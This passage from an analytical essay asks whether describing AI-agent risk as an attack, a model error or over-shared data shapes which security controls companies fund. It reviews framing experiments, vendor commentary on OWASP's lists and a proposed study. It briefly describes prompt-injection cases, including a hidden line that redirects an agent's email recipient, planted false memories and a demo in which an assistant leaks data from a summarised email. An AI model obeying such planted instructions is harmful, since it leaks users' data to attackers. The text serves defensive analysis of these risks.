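3. It measures success in its own terms.
4. Failures that its measures miss therefore go unfunded.

Some evidence suggests that it matters which team is responsible for a risk. Several of the IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed left risks to other teams, and an outside researcher blamed part of the delay in fixing EchoLeak on the time Microsoft took to involve the right people. But responsibility could shape the framing rather than result from it. A security team that happens to discover a leak may describe it as an attack because attacks are its job.

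The evidence on familiar tools is mixed. OpenAI's security team responded to its agents' activity in July by closing a route and removing credentials, but its leaders may not have known about the message board. Replit announced changes to both its agent's behaviour and the agent's access to data, so a company doesn't always stay within one framing.

Gaps in the tests are easier to show than a causal link between framing and the choice of controls. Neither AgentDojo nor InjecAgent measures the harm an agent does without an attacker. A security team that relied on these tests could report steady progress while its agent kept confusing people who share a name.

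There is almost no direct evidence on whether framing affects how companies divide their budgets among controls. Published surveys and acquisitions don't show how any one company divided its budget, or why. Experiments on framing test whether the description of a problem changes the remedy that one person chooses, and they leave out the effects of teams and budgets.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

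The best-known of these experiments concern crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave people a short report on rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Some read that crime was a beast and others that it was a virus, but the crime figures were the same. The researchers sorted people's proposed solutions into enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences, and social reform, such as better schools and less poverty.

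| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | What people chose | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In phrases throughout the report | A remedy, in their own words | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | In one word of the first sentence | A remedy, in their own words | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Only in a separate task, naming a synonym for the word | A remedy, in their own words | 64% | 65% |
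| 4 | In one word of the first sentence | One of four areas to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | In one word of the last sentence | One of four areas to investigate | 31% | 36% |

The first experiment used 485 students, and the others used between about 170 and 250 online workers each. The differences in experiments 3 and 5 were not statistically significant. The same word had no effect when it came at the end of the report, so Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by guiding how people interpret what they read next. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% of the students named the metaphor, and most named the statistics.

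The fourth experiment is the most relevant to incident investigations because the metaphor changed what people wanted to find out. If managers behave similarly, one who first hears the invented leak described as an attack might ask for the mail logs, while one who first hears it described as over-sharing might ask who could open the folder. Each would then collect evidence that favoured the description they heard first.

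A 2013 follow-up by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of remedies. It appeared even among people who couldn't remember which metaphor they had read.

### The failed replication and the reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four experiments and found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. They added a neutral version that called crime a "problem", and versions without other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". The first experiment had 253 Dutch participants, and the other three had 259, 252 and 1,026 Americans.

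Participants ranked five remedies, and the researchers counted how many of each person's top two involved enforcement. In the largest experiment, the averages were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral version. The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the researchers chose the fourth's sample size to do so.

Reading about crime increased support for enforcement, whichever version people read. In the two experiments that asked for people's views both before and after, average support rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. However, three of the five remedies on the list counted as enforcement, which may have affected the result. An alarming incident report might likewise make a company want stricter controls, regardless of how the report described the cause.

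Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that neighbourhood watch programmes, one of those three remedies, no longer belonged under enforcement. People had rated the programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than to reform in 2011, but a new group rated them as closer to reform in 2014. After the researchers reclassified the programmes as reform, people who had read "beast" chose enforcement about five percentage points more often, both in the largest of the Steen experiments and in a new one with 526 people.

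This reanalysis is weak evidence because its result depends heavily on how one remedy is classified. Under the old classification, the combined data showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore ran another experiment without the disputed remedy, in which 521 people chose between more street patrols and better education. They chose patrols 61.0% of the time after "beast" and 53.4% of the time after "virus".

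This result was reported as significant because more than half of all choices matched the metaphor. That test can mislead if one remedy is more popular overall and the groups differ in size. When the two percentages are compared directly, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

A broader review, *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019), gives more support to framing effects. It combined experiments with 34,783 participants in total. Burgers also worked on the failed replication. Metaphorical frames shifted people's political beliefs and attitudes compared with neutral descriptions, and frames built on a whole concept had larger effects than single words. For example, coverage can use a concept frame by treating an election as a military campaign,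 even without military words.

A threat framing comes with a cause, an asset to protect and a responsible team, so it resembles a concept frame more than a single word. The crime experiments may therefore understate its influence. These studies make it likely that a framing can affect individual choices, but they don't justify expecting a shift as large as the 18 points in the first experiment.

### Beliefs about hackers and security advice

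For *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed home computer users and identified eight common beliefs about threats, four about viruses and other malicious software and four about hackers. People used these beliefs to decide which security software to use and which expert advice to follow. Someone who thinks hackers target only rich or famous people, for example, has little reason to protect an ordinary laptop.

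Wash also used these beliefs to explain why botnets, networks of computers that criminals secretly control, are hard to eliminate. Botnets exploit gaps in the beliefs, so many people do nothing to protect against them. This resembles the last step of the causal claim, in which a failure outside the framing gets no protection.

But the interviews can't establish whether the beliefs or the behavior came first. People used their beliefs to justify ignoring advice, and somebody who finds backups tedious might adopt a belief that makes them seem unnecessary. *Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015), a later survey, found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report protecting themselves. Having a definite picture of the threat may therefore matter, as well as which picture it is, although a survey can't establish cause either.

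### From individuals to professional teams

None of these studies involved a company choosing controls for an agent. The participants in the crime experiments spent a few minutes on an imaginary city and had no money at stake. A company's decision can take months and involve people who disagree. For example, a data protection officer can object when a security lead describes every leak as an attack.

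Professionals also start with firmer opinions. In the 2011 experiments, 49% of Republicans' answers matched the metaphor they had read, compared with 63% for everyone else. Experienced engineers might be similarly hard to influence, though technical knowledge differs from political loyalty.

However, a company repeats its framing far more often than an experimenter does. The framing can appear in a team's name, its monthly targets and its incident report form. A form with a field for the attacker's method but none for the folder's permissions will affect even an investigator who has no strong view. The experiments can't measure this accumulated effect.

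### Four vendors on OWASP's lists

Another explanation is that companies promote the framing that fits what they already sell, and customers buy what is on offer. Comparing vendors' comments on OWASP's lists is a partial test of this, because the vendors were all responding to the same project's work. The comments are evidence of how vendors present the risks, but not of how well their products work.

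Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) discusses the agentic list, as does the identity company Auth0. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), written for Akamai, discusses the LLM list. *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents* (Winks, 2026), written for the data-governance software company Atlan, starts from prompt injection's first-place ranking in the 2025 edition of that list.

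| Vendor | Main emphasis | Recommended product |
|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Finding every agent, then monitoring its tools, permissions and data | Prisma AIRS, a broad AI-security platform |
| Auth0 | A separate identity and short-lived permissions for each agent | Auth0 for AI Agents |
| Akamai | Inspecting prompts and responses, including questions that probe for weaknesses | Firewall for AI |
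| Atlan | Controlling which data an agent can retrieve and trust | Atlan's context layer |

Vendors' recommendations differ most clearly when they address the same risk, such as attacks that plant false memories in an agent. Palo Alto Networks recommends scanning the stored data for malicious instructions. Auth0 recommends keeping memories separate and checking whether the user may see each item. Winks recommends recording where each item came from and who validated it. These remedies correspond roughly to input security, access control and data governance, and each vendor sells the one it recommends.

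Akamai's emphasis differs from OWASP's ranking. Meiri names Hidden Context Exposure as one of two risks that gained prominence in 2026. OWASP widened that entry but moved it down from seventh place to eighth. Akamai was about to release a detector for attackers who question an assistant to learn about its tools and rules. Such questioning is part of the same risk. Akamai had also studied more than 170 assistants, so its interest may come from its research as well as its sales plans.

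Winks uses the leading input-security risk to argue for data governance. Winks says most companies are "over-invested" in testing prompts and under-invested in controlling what agents can know, which Winks calls the root cause. The first version of the invented leak shows a weakness in this argument. The agent needed the customer list for its task, so a check on what it could retrieve would have allowed it to retrieve the list, and the stranger's hidden line would still have changed the recipient.

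The vendors differ in how much they claim for their products. Auth0 acknowledges that identity software can't stop three of the ten agentic risks, including supply-chain flaws, at their source, but calls identity "your most important tool" because it limits the damage. Winks presents Atlan's product as a complement to security tools. Palo Alto Networks claims to cover all ten risks and describes its measures for four in detail.

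Auth0 sold login software long before companies used agents, so its view of agent risk can't have led it into that business. The match between what each vendor emphasizes and what it sells therefore supports the rival explanation of what vendors say. But four vendors are a small sample, and a company with nothing relevant to sell would have had less reason to write about the lists. Three of the four also recommend least privilege, so they disagree more about whose software should enforce it than about what an agent needs.

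The rival explanation also needs evidence about customers. If a vendor persuades a customer to see agent risk as an identity problem and the customer then buys identity software, the framing caused the purchase, even though the vendor had a commercial reason to promote it. The framing is irrelevant only if the customer would have bought the product anyway and adopted the vendor's description afterward, for instance because the product came with an existing contract.

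### OWASP's sponsors

OWASP's project also has commercial backers. In September 2026, OWASP announced four new sponsors: F5 and WitnessAI at the gold level, and Evoke Security and Mondoo at the silver level. A year earlier, F5 had agreed to buy the filtering company CalypsoAI. The project's Steve Wilson is also chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company.

OWASP can reply that hundreds of experts contribute to its lists, the work is open and anyone can read the result. The sponsors and supporters also compete with one another. A filtering company and an identity company would want different risks at the top of the list, which makes it harder for either to control the ranking. The announcement contains no evidence that a sponsor influenced any entry's position.

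Openness protects less well against a bias that the contributors share. Hundreds of security practitioners can disagree about which attack matters most and still all think of agent risk as a security problem. That shared view would help explain why Misinformation did poorly in the practitioners' vote but well in the incident data, even if sponsors had no improper influence.

### Exposure, law, measurement and demonstrations

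The simplest alternative explanation is that companies face different dangers. A company whose agent reads thousands of strangers' emails has good reason both to call prompt injection its main problem and to buy protection against it. Framing and controls would therefore be correlated across companies even if the framing had no influence on the controls.

Legal duties can also determine controls directly. The GDPR requires a company that handles Europeans' personal data to limit how it uses that data, whether its managers worry most about attackers, model errors or folders. The data team may therefore get a budget for compliance before anyone discusses agents. But vendors can exaggerate such duties. Winks writes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework "mandates" threat modelling for attacks of this kind, although the framework is voluntary.

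Input security probably benefits from being easier to measure. A team can test an agent with a set of planted instructions before and after installing a filter and report the change as a single percentage. Showing that an agent rarely errs can take thousands of clean runs, and over-sharing looks like normal use in the logs. But researchers built large collections of injection tests because they already considered injection important, so the ease of measurement may partly be a result of framing.

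Some failures are also easier to show an audience. A researcher can display a harmless-looking email, ask an assistant to summarise it and let people watch the assistant leak private data. An agent that picks the wrong recipient one time in fifty is harder to demonstrate because it would usually work correctly. Most of the demonstrated attacks in ROGUE-AI's catalogue were prompt injections. Scott Clinton, who chairs OWASP's GenAI Security Project, cited what the project saw at Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences, as a sign that practitioners need its guidance. Such conferences plausibly influence budgets, but nobody has measured by how much.

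### An experiment with matched teams

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving similar teams the same agent, the same budget and different descriptions of the problem. Each team might include a security engineer, an AI engineer, a data specialist and a product manager. All teams would receive a priced catalogue of controls and the log from the invented leak, which doesn't show why the list went out. Each team would also receive a covering memo, assigned at random, that described the leak as an attack, a model error, an over-shared folder or "an incident".

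The researchers would record which information each team requested first and how it divided its budget. They would then install the chosen controls and run the agent through all three versions of the leak, because teams could divide their budgets differently and still end up with equally good protection.

Varying the memo would test only the framing. To compare it with the other explanations, the researchers would randomly vary other conditions too:

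| What differs between teams | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The description in the memo | Framing |
| The profession of the team's leader | Responsibility and familiar tools |
| A discount from a vendor the company supposedly already uses | Existing products |
| A stated legal duty to protect customer data | Law |
| A ready-made test for only one kind of failure | Ease of measurement |
| A live demonstration of only one kind of failure | Demonstrations |
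| The number of strangers' emails the agent reads | Actual exposure |

If the memo changed spending only when it also changed who led the team, the framing would work mainly by assigning responsibility. If a discount changed spending regardless of the memo's content, that would support the rival explanation.

The main obstacle is the number of teams needed. Suppose half the teams with a neutral memo spend most of their budget on input controls, and a memo about an attack raises that to 58%, a difference similar to the one in the 2015 experiment on patrols and education. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the researchers would need about 600 teams per memo, or 2,400 professionals in total. Detecting an 18-point difference would take about 110 teams per memo. With 30 teams per memo, they could reliably detect only differences of more than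 30 points.

Recording the exact share of the budget, instead of which control got the most, would reduce these numbers. Researchers could also start with individual professionals, who are easier to recruit, and bring in teams only if the memo affects individuals.

Researchers could run a cheaper but weaker test using company records. When a company moves responsibility for its agents from the security team to the data team, they could compare the dates of the new problem statement, the new budget and the purchases. If the purchases came before the new problem statement, that would be evidence that the framing did not cause them. However, companies often reorganise after a serious incident, and the incident alone could change their spending.
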